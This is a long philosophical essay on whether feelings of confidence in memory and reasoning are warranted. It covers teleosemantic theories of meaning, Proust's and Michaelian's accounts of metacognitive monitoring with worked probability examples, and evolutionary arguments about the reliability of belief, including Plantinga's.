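Dretske's version puts more weight on the producer. In his terms, one state indicates another if, given certain background conditions, it never occurs without the other. Indication leaves no room for error, so he proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. He noticed a difficulty himself. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them along the earth's magnetic field, down to sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, they swim up and die. This is a mistake if the magnets have the function of indicating low oxygen, but not if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

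The woman's monitor likewise responds to rightness, if at all, through cues such as speed. If its function is to indicate that recall was easy, all 80 of her "sure" verdicts may be accurate. Dretske answered that the creature must be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. People can probably learn new signs that they are right. If so, no fixed list of cues captures the feeling's function, but philosophers disagree about whether this solves the problem.

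Karen Neander's later theory makes it harder to dismiss the idea that confidence means ease of recall. She holds that a perceptual state means what selection shaped the system to respond to. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things because they were often food, but its visual system can't respond to nutritional value. For Neander, the frog's perceptual state therefore means "something small, dark and moving", while for Millikan it means "frog food". By analogy, a state of confidence would mean that an answer came easily.

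The analogy is weak, though, because Neander offers the theory only for sensory perception. She also holds that when a system responds to a nearby cause as a means of responding to a more distant one, its state represents the distant one. If the woman heard people call the man Martin for years, the name comes to her so quickly partly because it is his name, so a response to that speed could also be a response to the fact that he is named Martin.

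David Papineau starts from desires instead. He holds that a belief's truth condition is, roughly, whatever guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires behind them. The woman wants to greet the man by name. Other things being equal, her greeting succeeds if the name is right, however slowly it came to her. "This is right" therefore seems the better reading of her sureness. The choice of reading makes a large difference, because the same 80 feelings are true 90% of the time if they mean "this is right", and perhaps 100% of the time if they mean only that recall was easy.

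### Why correlations are not enough

Could a more careful theory of correlations avoid functions altogether? Sebastián and Artiga, in *Information and Metacognition*, argue that it could not. They concentrate on a theory they draw from the psychologist Marius Usher, on which a state R represents S if and only if:

- S makes R more probable than anything else does: P(R | S) > P(R | S′) for every other S′;
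- R makes S more probable than any other representation does: P(S | R) > P(S | R′) for every other R′.

Neither probability has to be 1, so R can sometimes occur without S, and error is possible.

Chains of causes create a problem for Usher's conditions. When someone watches a red ball roll past, her brain forms one state for red and another for motion, and these produce a combined state for a moving red thing. The combined state ought to be about the ball. Sebastián and Artiga first claimed that it correlates at least as well with the motion state as with the ball. Dan Ryder, a philosopher who commented on the paper, pointed out that if plenty of moving things aren't red, the motion state will often occur without the combined one. They conceded this and accepted his repair, which is that the colour and motion states together produce the combined state more reliably than the ball does. The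 ball acts through those two states, and something can go wrong on the way. Usher's conditions would then classify an ordinary perception as a metarepresentation, a representation of another representation.

Metacognition is a good test case because the opposite confusion is possible too. In the table of 100 recollections, a name is right 80% of the time given that the woman recalls it, and 90% of the time given that she feels sure. Her sureness about "Martin" is therefore a better sign of the man's name than the recollection is. The condition on P(S | R) gives no reason to say that the feeling is about her memory and not about him. (Sebastián and Artiga's own figures for a case like this don't fit together. They suppose that red things activate a visual state 60% of the time but activate it *strongly* more than 80% of the time.)

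The condition on P(R | S) usually prevents the mistake, because she can't feel sure of a name before it comes to mind. But suppose the feeling can also be triggered directly by another cue that happens to accompany the fact in her surroundings. The feeling might then correlate more closely with the fact than with the recollection. Sebastián and Artiga find it unreasonable that her ability to think about her own mind should depend on such a coincidence. Rosa Cao, the other commentator, replied that this begs the question, and asked why we should insist that a state is about the mind if something in the world predicts it best. Sebastián and Artiga answer that cognitive theories need the distinction between states about the world and states about the mind. In *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?* they add that the same relation presumably connects a perception with its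 object and a metarepresentation with the perception it is about, though perceptions and metarepresentations play very different roles.

Perhaps the difference is that some states have the function of indicating things in the world, while others have the function of indicating mental states. Sebastián and Artiga doubt that this is enough by itself, since we would still have to explain why a state has one of these functions and not the other. They also suspect that if a function were specific enough to answer the question, the appeal to information would be unnecessary. Cao wouldn't mind that, and she suggests looking at what the organism has to deal with. It must deal with a ball to catch it, but with one of its own states to revise or discount that state. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* discusses a likely example from Nicholas Shea, a brain signal which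 indicates that another state's estimate of reward was inaccurate.

The woman's confidence makes her call out to the man, but it also makes her stop searching her memory for other names. Stopping the search is a way of dealing with her own recollection, so the feeling is arguably about that recollection. It need not be a metarepresentation, a full thought about thinking. *Metacognition and metarepresentation* treats metacognition as functionally distinct because metarepresentations can be nested without limit and used freely in reasoning, while metacognition lacks these features. The belief "I have this one right" may put into words something that the feeling conveys more simply.

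### The map and the territory

The researcher Abram Demski proposes more generally in *Teleosemantics!* (2023) that a symbol means whatever some process optimized it to reflect accurately. That process can be learning or the training of machines as well as natural selection.

Demski uses selection to explain why a map is about a territory and not the reverse. Correlation can't explain this, because the information that two things carry about each other is symmetric. For two states X and Y, the measure is log₂[P(X and Y) / (P(X) × P(Y))], which stays the same when X and Y are swapped. In the table, "sure" and "true" give 0.72 / (0.8 × 0.8) = 1.125, or about 0.17 bits, in either order. According to Demski, the map is the part that the process selects to fit the other. If a map shows a bridge where there is none, mapmakers change the map, even though building a bridge would also improve the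 fit.

The fit between sureness and memory can also improve in two ways. A woman might learn from embarrassment to feel less sure of names she heard at loud parties, which changes her feeling to fit her memory. Or she might feel sure of everyone's name and then study the guest list until she knows them all, so that her memory comes to fit the feeling. Only the first kind of change helps make the feeling *about* her memory. If people only ever made the second kind, their sureness would be more like a goal than a report of what they remember.

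Demski's formulation mentions accuracy, but that doesn't establish warrant, because a process can select for accuracy without achieving much of it. Demski imagines a blindfolded person in Paris who believes she is in London. Her picture of her surroundings may be detailed and entirely wrong, but it is still about her surroundings.

### An alarm that is usually false

Suppose a small animal's alarm call is right 1 time in 20. Fleeing lowers fitness by 1 unit, and escaping a real predator raises it by 50. Over twenty alarms, fleeing loses 20 units and gains 50, so selection keeps both the call and the habit of fleeing in response. It would do so for any call that was right more than 1 time in 50. On Millikan's theory, the call means "danger" because fleeing helped only when there was danger, even though the call is false 95% of the time.

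Selection can even favour the less accurate caller. Suppose predators come 10 times in a season, and a caller gains 50 for each visit it detects and loses 1 for each alarm it gives. A nervous caller gives 200 alarms and detects all 10 visits, for a return of 500 − 200 = 300. A careful caller gives 10 alarms, 5 of them right, for a return of 250 − 10 = 240. The nervous caller does better, even though its alarms are only a tenth as likely to be true.

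Perhaps the call means something weaker, like "there may be danger". This reading may be hard to rule out, since Martínez argues in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* that Millikan's theory leaves meanings indeterminate. It would make almost every alarm true, but only because the weaker meaning is so easy to satisfy. The animals that hear the call would be no better informed about predators than under the stronger reading.

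The payoffs justify fleeing without justifying the belief that a predator is there. Likewise, a sense of doubt that selection preserved because it occasionally prevented disaster could have a function and a clear meaning yet be very unreliable. Graham's requirement of reliability excludes such cases, but that requirement doesn't come from teleosemantics.

### Always false and still useful

Some of those alarms are at least true, but Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, argues that a useful representation might never be true. In reliable misrepresentation, a creature is mistaken every time it uses the representation to attribute a property to something, and it makes the same mistake in the same kinds of circumstances. She originally required only that most or all of these attributions be false, but Marc Artiga suggested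 "all" to exclude danger signals with many false alarms. Her main example is colour. If nothing is really coloured, people who see ripe tomatoes as red are wrong every time, but they make the same mistake about every ripe tomato, and this helps them find tomatoes.

Under teleosemantics, a state can be false every time it occurs, but only temporarily. If a state once meant P, but the Ps have all disappeared and it now occurs whenever Q is present, it is always false. But if responding to Q is useful, selection will start to preserve the state for that, and in later generations it will mean Q and be true again. Mendelovici thinks a theory of mental representation has to allow for stable cases as well. Artiga agrees that teleosemantics can't allow for them, but denies that this is a problem. A teleosemanticist can say that if the response to tomatoes was useful because of how they reflect light,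 then that is what it represents. This is reasonable for a frog, but it is less comfortable to use a theory of meaning to settle whether tomatoes are red.

The same disagreement could arise about memory. Suppose remembering always comes with a sense that the memory is an exact copy of what happened, and no memory ever is. If Mendelovici is right, selection could keep this sense because roughly accurate memories are useful, and its long usefulness wouldn't show that it had ever been true. If Artiga is right, the sense means something weaker, such as "this is close enough", and it was true on the occasions that mattered. Teleosemantics then does guarantee some past truth, but only because it assigns meanings that make the successful uses true, and those may be as few as 1 in 20 uses.

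Teleosemantics would supply a standard of correctness for the woman's sureness. If her sureness means "this is right", then 8 of her 80 "sure" verdicts were mistakes and not just odd responses to familiar names. But someone still had to check the names to find out how many verdicts were mistakes.

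## Feelings of knowing and the case for trusting them

The woman is right more often when she feels sure, possibly because her sureness responds to signs of how well her memory is working, and her brain has learned from years of being right and wrong how reliable those signs are.

### What the feeling responds to

In *Metacognitive Diversity*, Joëlle Proust introduces the feeling of knowing with the example of trying to recall Mark Twain's original surname. The feeling is puzzling because it seems to concern a name that one doesn't yet have in mind.

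In *How does metacognition work?*, the philosopher Proust compares three explanations of feelings of knowing. The first is that people directly observe the contents of their memory. The second is that they infer what they know from their sensations and background beliefs, using the same skills they use to interpret other people. Proust defends the third, that the brain predicts whether a memory search will succeed from how the search is going, without inspecting the memory itself.

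In support, she points out that people can have a strong feeling of knowing when the fragments that come to mind are wrong, which would be odd if they could see the stored name. Psychologists have suggested that the brain might instead use cues such as how much partial information comes to mind, how much effort the search takes and how familiar the question is. Recordings from single neurons in rats suggest what such cues look like in the brain. A rat's uncertainty about a perceptual decision correlates with how soon the neural activity begins, how intense it is and whether it becomes coherent.

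These cues can mislead because they concern the processing and not the subject matter. As Proust told Richard Marshall in an interview, larger print makes a sentence easier to read, and readers then judge it more likely to be true.

These feelings also require little of the thinker. On Proust's view, an animal can feel uncertain without knowing that it has a mind, just as it can feel hungry without knowing anything about hunger. Rhesus monkeys and bottlenosed dolphins can learn to decline a trial when two stimuli are hard to tell apart. Animals responded in the same way when experimenters rewarded them after every ten trials rather than after each one, which suggests that they hadn't only learned which responses bring rewards. If Proust is right, the woman could feel sure of "Martin" without thinking "I have this one right", which requires some idea of what it is to be right.

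### Feedback and the brain in the lab

Proust appeals to feedback to explain why quick recall should be a sign of truth. The brain compares what it predicted from its cues with what happened, and adjusts how strong the cues must be before it predicts success again. If the woman calls out "Martin" and the man looks blank, a name that comes to her just as quickly next time should feel a little less certain.

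Proust's account is externalist because the woman need not know that any of this has happened, and she usually can't judge how good the feedback was. In the interview with Marshall, Proust says that feedback biased in a person's favour makes her overconfident and feedback biased against her makes her underconfident. Without feedback, the feelings don't develop.

Proust makes the point against internalists with a thought experiment about a "brain in the lab". Combined with her remarks on feedback, it runs roughly as follows. The woman grew up among people who corrected her when she got names wrong. A second thinker is a brain in a laboratory, where scientists control everything it takes to be the results of its efforts to remember. They tell it that it is right whenever a name comes quickly, whether or not the name is correct. Both thinkers end up feeling sure of names that come quickly, and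 the feeling is the same from the inside. But only the woman's feeling was shaped by feedback that depended on whether she was right. An internalist who grounds warrant in the feeling itself cannot distinguish her trained feeling from the brain's illusory one.

An internalist could accept this and say, as many people do about the deceived twin, that both thinkers are equally justified and one of them is unlucky. So the thought experiment doesn't refute internalism, but it does show that an internalist has to leave the difference between the two educations out of justification. That difference seems too important to ignore if warrant is supposed to lead to true beliefs. Proust sides only partly with the externalists. She thinks that people are responsible for what they decide on the basis of their feelings, and that a theory of justification therefore has to combine internalist and externalist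 requirements.

The case is also awkward for selectionists, because the lab thinker has two histories. Natural selection may have kept the human capacity to learn from feedback because the feedback usually came from the facts. It works in her as it did in her ancestors, though outside its normal conditions, so on Graham's account her sureness might still have the lowest grade of warrant. But her particular habit of trusting quick names has persisted because it agreed with what the scientists told her. By this shorter history, the habit never had the function of tracking truth. A selectionist who agrees with Proust that education makes the difference should consider both what a thinker has learned and her inherited capacity to learn it.

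### How much a monitor can add

Feedback explains how a monitor might become accurate. In *Metacognition and Endorsement* (2012), Kourken Michaelian asks how an accurate monitor affects the resulting beliefs. He divides remembering into two stages. Retrieval produces a representation, for example that the man's name is Martin. An endorsement mechanism then accepts or rejects it, and a belief forms only if the mechanism accepts it.

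To work out how reliable the resulting beliefs are, Michaelian adapts a formula from research on lie detection. It is an application of Bayes' rule. Let T mean that the recollection is true and A that the monitor accepts it:

P(T | A) = P(A | T) × P(T) / [P(A | T) × P(T) + P(A | not T) × P(not T)]

The woman's recollections are true 80% of the time. She feels sure of 90% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. If she believes only what she feels sure of, the share of her beliefs that are true is

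0.9 × 0.8 / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.72 / 0.80 = 90%.

The improvement is easier to see in odds. Before we consider her feeling, the odds that a recollection is true are 4 to 1. She is 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25 times as likely to feel sure of a true name as of a false one, so when she feels sure, the odds rise to 9 to 1. A monitor that accepts everything is equally likely to accept a true name and a false one, so it leaves the odds at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

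A monitor that rejects anything will usually reject some truths too. Michaelian defines a system's "power" as the share of occasions on which it delivers a true belief, where the total includes occasions when it delivers no belief. The woman's monitor lowers her power from 80% to 72%. The table below also shows how two hypothetical monitors from Michaelian would affect her memory. One is biased towards acceptance, much as people are when they listen to others, and the other is fairly sensitive to both truth and error.

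| Monitor | True names accepted | False names accepted | Beliefs that are true | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| The woman's | 90% | 40% | 90% | 72% |
| Biased towards acceptance | 75% | 65% | 82% | 60% |
| Sensitive | 80% | 20% | 94% | 64% |

The biased monitor is hardly worth having, since it discards a quarter of the true names and raises the share of beliefs that are true by only two percentage points. If only 40% of recollections were true, 73% of beliefs would still be true with the sensitive monitor, but only 60% with the woman's own. The same feeling of sureness therefore supports a belief much less when the memory behind it is poor.

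None of these monitors is perfect, but even one that makes many mistakes can improve the beliefs that pass through it. Michaelian concludes that an imperfect monitor does not need a second monitor to check it.

Michaelian thinks that human memory needs this kind of help. It holds records of dreams, plans, novels and gossip along with records of what happened, usually without any record of where each one came from. Psychologists have found that people infer the source from what a memory is like. Memories of imagined events tend to have less vivid perceptual detail and often include traces of the effort of imagining. People usually make these inferences quickly and without noticing, but they can slow down and raise their standards when a mistake would be serious, as a witness in court might. This makes memory more reliable but less powerful, because they also reject some accurate memories.

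Whether real monitors do well enough is much less certain. Michaelian admits that nobody can measure with any precision how often retrieval is accurate or how well people sort its results. He instead argues that retrieval alone is probably not reliable enough, assumes on evolutionary grounds that the beliefs people form from memory are highly reliable, and proposes that good monitoring would explain the difference. This is a reasonable argument for monitoring, but a selectionist can't then cite the success of monitoring as evidence that evolution favoured accurate memory, because the argument already assumes something very close to that.

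### The feeling that a conclusion follows

People also rely on their reasoning, and Nicholas Shea, in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, proposes that steps of reasoning come with a feeling of their own. He starts from Paul Boghossian's example of a man who, whenever he thinks about how much fun he is having, goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The content of the first thought brings on the second, but the second doesn't seem to him to follow from the first, as it would in ordinary inference.

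Shea suggests that the missing ingredient is a "feeling of reliability" that attaches to the inferential step. The feeling roughly tracks how reliable that pattern of inference is, and affects whether the thinker goes ahead or stops to reconsider. An explicit belief that the conclusion follows from the premises would require young children to have concepts like "follows". It also threatens a regress, because the belief would act as one more premise, and the thinker would then have to see that the conclusion follows from the longer list.

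Two of his examples illustrate it. Suppose cards with a green top have a red bottom. This card has a green top, so it has a red bottom. Now suppose cards with a blue top have a yellow bottom. This card does not have a yellow bottom, so it does not have a blue top. Both inferences are valid, but most people find the first smoother.

Shea expects experience to shape the feeling in at least three ways: through contradictions, failed expectations and, perhaps most of all, other people's reactions. Students who are new to logic often argue from "if P then Q" and "Q" to "P". After exercises and corrections, this inference comes less easily to them, and Shea thinks it very likely starts to feel less reliable too. He extends the idea to inferences that aren't logically valid but work well in our world, such as from "it's a whale" to "it's a mammal".

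The evidence for the proposal is mostly indirect. Experiments have concentrated on how right a *conclusion* feels, which depends partly on whether the inference is valid but also on how quickly the answer comes and how familiar it is. It is still a hypothesis that the step itself has a separate feeling. If it is correct, Proust's account of memory also applies to reasoning, along with its main weakness. When people calibrate the feeling mostly through others' reactions, no one will object to a fallacy that everyone shares, and it may come to feel perfectly reliable.

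### If teaching did the selecting

Cecilia Heyes and co-authors proposed in 2020 that human metacognition is largely culturally inherited. On this view, people acquire much of their ability to judge their own minds from parents, teachers and companions rather than from their genes. The experiments with monkeys and rats suggest that some monitoring needs no culture, so the thesis is most plausible as an account of how people learn to interpret and report their feelings.

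The Institut Jean Nicod's *PROUST Joëlle*, a summary of her work, reports that Proust's research group found different patterns of epistemic development in European, Japanese and Mayan children, which correspond to differences among adults. This fits the thesis but doesn't establish it, because children everywhere might inherit the same way of learning from feedback and receive different feedback. Cultural inheritance requires that people also pass on the habits themselves, as when a mother teaches her son never to say he is sure of a face unless he can remember where he saw it.

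Such a habit can have a selected-effect function, but its function depends on why people kept and copied it. If parents correct children for being wrong, and the habits that survive are the ones that prevent errors, then accuracy explains their survival and would be the sort of epistemic benefit Simion asks for. If parents mainly reward children for sounding decisive, or for being modest in front of their elders, the habits have a social function and do not warrant anyone's sureness.

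The two kinds of function may overlap. In a comment on her own post, Proust reports the psychologist Chris Frith's view that conscious metacognitive feelings have a mainly social function, which is to let people convey how strong their knowledge is. Listeners benefit only if the speaker's confidence correlates with accuracy, but speakers may gain from seeming surer than they should be.

Teaching would also change what counts as normal conditions. If a habit spread through schools in the last century, its normal conditions would be roughly those schools and the life around them, which are much more like the woman's street than her remote ancestors' surroundings were. But these conditions would also be local and could disappear within a generation. The same feeling of sureness might have different functions in two women from different communities, or a woman's warranted feeling might stop being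 reliable when she moves abroad. However, the relevant history would be much easier to study than the selection of an inherited monitor, because researchers can watch parents and teachers at work.

### Feelings as evidence

Evidentialists think that the woman needs no such history. They hold that a belief is justified when it fits the believer's evidence, and on the version discussed here, all of that evidence is in the believer's mind. Critics have objected that people have little evidence for what they remember, because the imagery is often faint or absent. Matthew Frise (2018) argues in *Metacognition As Evidence for Evidentialism* that research on metacognition has found the missing evidence.

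Frise gives the example of Smith, an ordinary American who correctly answers that the first postmaster general was Benjamin Franklin. Smith has a feeling of knowing, the name comes to him fluently, and he automatically takes this fluency as a sign that the answer is familiar. Frise argues that the best explanation of all three experiences includes the truth of the answer. Smith probably feels this way because he has come across the answer before. Since the question has one true answer and countless false ones, he is more likely to have come across the true one repeatedly than any particular false one. Rival explanations do worse. For example, if Smith had feelings of knowing about whatever came to mind, it would be mysterious how he lives a normal life and agrees with other people about the past.

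For Frise, Smith is justified if he is disposed to see the truth of the answer as part of the best explanation of his experiences. He doesn't have to go through this argument. The lab thinker has the same experiences as the woman and presumably the same explanation available, so she is justified too. Frise also thinks that Proust begs the question against internalists. Proust concludes that feelings don't justify where they are unreliable, but this follows only if whatever justifies must be reliable, which internalists deny.

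He adds an argument against reliabilism. Remembering draws on other beliefs, and a good process can give bad results if it starts from false ones. Reliabilists therefore usually require only conditional reliability, meaning that the process yields mostly true beliefs when all the beliefs it draws on are true. But people nearly always have some false belief in the background when they remember, if only about what they used to be like. So we can't infer from memory's good record how it would do with true beliefs alone. It might even do worse, since memory alters what it receives and some of the errors may cancel out.

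Frise argues against a relaxed reliabilist test that requires only most of the input beliefs to be true. In the example, someone joins five of her beliefs with "and". If only three or four are true, the conjunction is false. The process would fail the relaxed test, though it looks like a model of justified reasoning when she is justified in believing each of the five.

Michaelian can avoid this argument because he doesn't require conditional reliability. He measures a system by the share of true beliefs among those it actually produces, so the woman's 90% doesn't depend on how her memory would perform with perfect inputs. But as Frise notes about a similar view, someone whose senses had massively deceived her could then lose justification for her memories as well. A selectionist like Graham might accept Michaelian's measure and avoid this problem, because he counts only reliability in normal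 conditions.

Michaelian also doubts that monitoring gives people evidence they could use. His account requires only that some features of a recollection affect whether it becomes a belief. Monitoring need not produce an explicit verdict, and if it does, other parts of the mind typically can't access it. But Frise's evidence is the conscious feeling and the experience of fluent recall. This is a good answer to Michaelian when there is a feeling to notice. When a name comes to mind and someone uses it without noticing any feeling, Frise would have to find the evidence in mental states the person is not aware of, which he thinks is possible. It is also hard to know whether a small child has the dispositions that Frise attributes to Smith.

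Proust can instead reply that familiar answers tend to be true only where people mostly repeat truths. The scientists could repeat a false name to the lab thinker until it felt as familiar to her as "Franklin" does to Smith. Frise would say that she is justified in believing the false name is the answer. He may be right about what is reasonable for her to believe, but her feeling is still a poor guide to the truth. Frise therefore makes a good case that people can be justified without knowing anything about the history of their feelings, but he doesn't show that the feelings would be much use as guides without the right kind of history.

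### Does the feeling guide anyone by itself?

Jennifer Nagel (2014), in *The Meanings of Metacognition*, agrees with Proust that these feelings help people regulate their thinking, but doubts that the feelings can do this unless people also attribute mental states to themselves.

Nagel's best evidence is an experiment by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, who asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively. The people asked for twelve found the task harder, and afterwards they rated themselves as *less* assertive than the others did, though they had produced twice as many examples. They apparently took the difficulty to mean that they had few such memories. The effect disappeared when the experimenters told people that the background music made this kind of recall harder. Nagel concludes that the feeling of difficulty influenced people only while they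 took it to be about their own memory.

Nagel also describes an experiment by Christian Unkelbach. People normally rate a trivia statement as more likely to be true if its colours make it easy to read. Unkelbach briefly trained participants with feedback indicating that the easily read statements were false, and they began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. They continued to do so when every statement was in black on white and some were easier only because they had appeared earlier. Nagel concludes that people learn what ease means, as a cat learns what the sound of a can opener means. She objects that Proust treats ease too much as a fixed sign of success.

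The second experiment seems to me less damaging to Proust than the first.

Feedback changed how people interpreted a feeling, as her account predicts, and participants reported no awareness that the colours had affected their judgements. A cat can respond to a can opener without any concept of one. The music result is harder for her to explain, because people's beliefs about their own recall changed the effect of the feeling. Proust, in *The Representational Structure of Feelings*, holds that background beliefs can stop a feeling from controlling what someone does but can't fully suppress it. On that reading, the participants still felt the difficulty but overrode it. Schwarz's ratings are compatible with this reading but don't rule out the alternative.

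Nagel finds the animal evidence inconclusive too. She cites the psychologist Nate Kornell, who thinks animals probably don't monitor their certainty. A monkey that declines a hard trial may be responding, without any conscious feeling of doubt, to its own slowness or wavering, which an observer could also see.

If Nagel is right about people, the woman's reliance on her feeling of sureness involves a belief that the feeling shows she is remembering the name and not just finding it familiar. Even if good feedback had calibrated the feeling perfectly, she could still go wrong if someone had taught her to misread it. So the belief would need its own warrant.

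## Did selection favour accurate self-assessment?

On the selectionist accounts, the woman's sureness is warranted only if her ancestors' monitors persisted because they were accurate. Philosophers used to think that evolution made our faculties almost certain to be reliable, because true beliefs help creatures survive and so creatures with reliable faculties left more descendants, including us. W. V. Quine wrote in 1969 that creatures who keep drawing the wrong lessons from experience have a "pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind". *Evolutionary debunking arguments, commonsense and scepticism* (Boucher 2020) quotes this line and lists Daniel Dennett among those who held a similar view. The argument has gaps even for perception and memory, and it has further gaps for self-assessment.

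### From survival to reliability

In *Rationality, Reliability, and Natural Selection*, Feldman (1988) breaks a version of the argument into steps. True beliefs are better for survival than false ones, so reliable ways of forming beliefs are better for survival than unreliable ones. Reliable ways of forming beliefs are rational, so being rational is an advantage. Since we have evolved, we must be rational.

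Feldman's first objection is that a strategy can be advantageous without anyone having it. Fitelson and Sober (1998) illustrate this in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, though for another purpose. Zebras don't have machine guns to use against lions because no ancestral zebra had one, not because machine guns would have been less useful than running away. Selection can only work on variants that occur.

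His second objection is that selection need not favour reliable strategies, even most of the time. The philosopher Stephen Stich emphasised an experiment in which John Garcia fed rats food with a distinctive taste and then made them ill with radiation. The rats then avoided that taste. Wild rats presumably fall ill for all sorts of reasons, so a rat that blames its last unfamiliar meal may be wrong more often than right. But avoiding a harmless food does little harm compared with eating poison twice, so the habit can persist for the same reason as an alarm call that is usually false.

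Feldman also thinks that some of Stich's criticisms fail because they depend on unsubstantiated interpretations of psychological experiments. Papineau's *The Evolution of Knowledge* gives a typical puzzle from this research. One person in 100 has a certain cancer. A test detects every case, but it also gives a positive result for 10% of the people who don't have it. How likely is someone with a positive result to have the cancer? Out of 1,000 people, 10 have it and test positive, and so do 99 who don't have it, so the answer is about 9%. Most people do very badly on puzzles like this. L. Jonathan Cohen argued that such mistakes might come from inattention or the strange setting, and that people's underlying ability to reason could still be sound. Papineau disagrees and takes the results more or less at face value. But even if he is right, people who get such puzzles wrong could still be right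 about simpler things, such as where the river is.

Boucher points out that Stich claimed only that we can't assume most of our beliefs are true just because we evolved, not that most of them are false.

### Plantinga's argument against naturalism

In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, Plantinga argues for a much stronger conclusion, that nobody can rationally accept both evolution and naturalism. By naturalism he means the belief that there is no God or anything like God. He doesn't object to evolution by itself, since God might have guided it to produce creatures with reliable minds.

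Let R be the claim that our faculties are reliable, N naturalism and E the claim that we evolved as current theory describes. Plantinga first asks how probable R is given N and E. Selection acts on what creatures do, so the answer depends on how their beliefs are related to their behaviour. He considers four possibilities for an imaginary population much like us:

1. Their beliefs don't cause their behaviour.
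2. Their beliefs cause their behaviour, but what they believe makes no difference. A belief is a structure of neurons, and it moves the muscles through its electrical properties, whatever its content.
3. What they believe affects their behaviour, but harmfully.
4. What they believe affects their behaviour, and helpfully.

On the first two possibilities, selection can't favour true beliefs over false ones. Plantinga sets the third aside as very unlikely. Most people assume the fourth, but he thinks that even then false beliefs could often produce behaviour that helps survival. In his example, Paul, a prehistoric hominid, sees a tiger. He might run because he wants to pet it and believes that the best way to do so is to run away from it. Plantinga admits that it's harder to see how *most* of Paul's beliefs could be false and still help him, so he looks for systematic errors. Perhaps Paul thinks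 that every plant and animal around him is a witch. He then believes "this witch bears sweet fruit", which is false but still leads him to the fruit.

Plantinga calls the idea of an exact calculation laughable, but he offers rough figures. Let C be the claim that the content of beliefs affects behaviour. He puts C at 0.3, R at 0.9 if C is true, and R at 0.2 if C is false, all given N and E. Then

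P(R | N and E) = (0.9 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.7) = 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41.

Someone who thinks these probabilities are impossible to estimate should, he says, regard the result as "inscrutable".

Plantinga next argues that either result gives the naturalist a defeater for R. Suppose you buy a thermometer and then learn that the factory's owner hates technology and deliberately makes some of his instruments unreliable. You can't say how likely yours is to work, but you would stop trusting it. A naturalist who follows the argument should likewise stop trusting her faculties. She then has a defeater for everything she believes, including naturalism and evolution. Plantinga adds that she can't use an argument to restore her trust, because she would have to rely on the same faculties.

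A materialist might reply that having a certain content is the same as having certain physical properties, so if those properties affect behaviour, the content does too. Plantinga answers that the properties would be just as useful if the content were false, so he gives each belief a 50% chance of being true. With 1,000 independent beliefs, the probability that at least 750 are true is then less than 10⁻⁵⁸.

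This tiny figure depends on the assumption that the beliefs are independent, but beliefs from one faculty tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose a creature has only one faculty, which is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or 10% of the time. Each belief still has a 50% chance of being true, but the probability that at least 750 of the 1,000 are true is now also about 50%, which is not negligible, though hardly reassuring.

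### Is useful belief usually true?

Several replies reject Plantinga's assumption that a belief's content can vary independently of the behaviour the belief causes. Law (2012), in *Naturalism, Evolution and True Belief*, thinks the two are conceptually linked. Suppose that part of what makes a state the belief that there is water to the south is that it sends thirsty animals south. If there is water to the south, the belief is true and selection will favour thirsty animals that have it. Law concludes that selection could favour true beliefs even if their content had no effect on behaviour.

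Dogramaci (2022), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Our Reliability*, imagines creatures that survive only if they get into a cave. A boulder with a traffic light on it blocks the entrance, and it moves only when a creature gives the right signal for the colour showing. Could the successful signals be inaccurate? Dogramaci thinks not. If uttering "red" opened the cave when the light was green, then "red" would mean green. He expects any plausible theory of meaning to agree, whether or not it is a form of teleosemantics. (His larger aim is to show that evolution can explain reliable moral beliefs as well as it explains reliable perception.)

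These replies work well against the story about petting the tiger. If Paul runs from tigers, pulls his children away from them and calms down when they leave, there is little reason to interpret him as wanting to pet them. The witch example is harder to answer, because "this witch bears sweet fruit" guides him as well as the truth would. One could say that the part of his belief that guides him is true, since the thing does bear sweet fruit. Fitelson and Sober use the zebra example to give a different answer. They argue that Plantinga would have to show that such systems of useful falsehoods were available to our ancestors, and they see no reason to think he could.

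They also object to Plantinga's use of probabilities. He treats the reliability of our faculties as one fact, but people are reliable on some subjects and unreliable on others. A theory may make each part of this pattern very probable but the whole pattern improbable. For example, if it gives 100 independent claims a probability of 0.99 each, the probability that all of them are true is about 0.37. It is also not obvious that a perfect designer would have given us the particular biases psychologists have found.

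Even a low probability for R would not automatically defeat belief in R. The chance of drawing the seven of diamonds from a full deck is 1 in 52, but someone who has just drawn it shouldn't conclude that the deck was rigged. She has other evidence about the deck, and a naturalist may have other reasons for believing R. Plantinga's thermometer example is persuasive because he stipulates that you have no other information about the temperature. He would answer that a naturalist's other reasons come from the same faculties whose reliability is in doubt, so the dispute becomes one about circularity rather than probability.

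Plantinga quotes Patricia Churchland's remark that in evolution truth "takes the hindmost". Fitelson and Sober respond that once we know that a set of beliefs produces useful behaviour, learning that they are true doesn't make them any more likely to have evolved. But true beliefs may still be more likely to evolve than false ones. Similarly, a low barometer reading is a sign of rain, even though it adds nothing to the forecast once we know that a storm is approaching. Plantinga's argument for 50% seems to leave out the possibility that true beliefs are more likely to evolve.

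In *Probability and defeaters* (2003), Plantinga concedes an error in a separate, preliminary argument that naturalistic evolution is probably false, but maintains that his main argument still holds. More recently, in *Interpreting the probabilities in Plantinga's evolutionary argument against naturalism*, Neels argues that Plantinga's other views limit how he can interpret the probabilities in his argument, and that it therefore applies less widely than he claims. I think the critics are right that the argument doesn't show naturalism to be self-defeating. It does show that survival alone is weak evidence of reliability until we know how a given kind of belief helped.

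### Truth as a means to fitness

Wilkins and Griffiths, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, try to supply this for one kind of belief after another. They first reject the slogan that selection favours fitness instead of truth. Some frogs signal to each other by waving a leg. Selection might have favoured this because it is silent or because it works in noisy places. The second explanation is probably correct, since leg-waving has evolved repeatedly in species that live by loud streams. But it makes no sense to ask whether leg-waving evolved because it works in noise *or* because it increases fitness, since working in noise is how it increases fitness. Forming true beliefs could likewise be a means to fitness.

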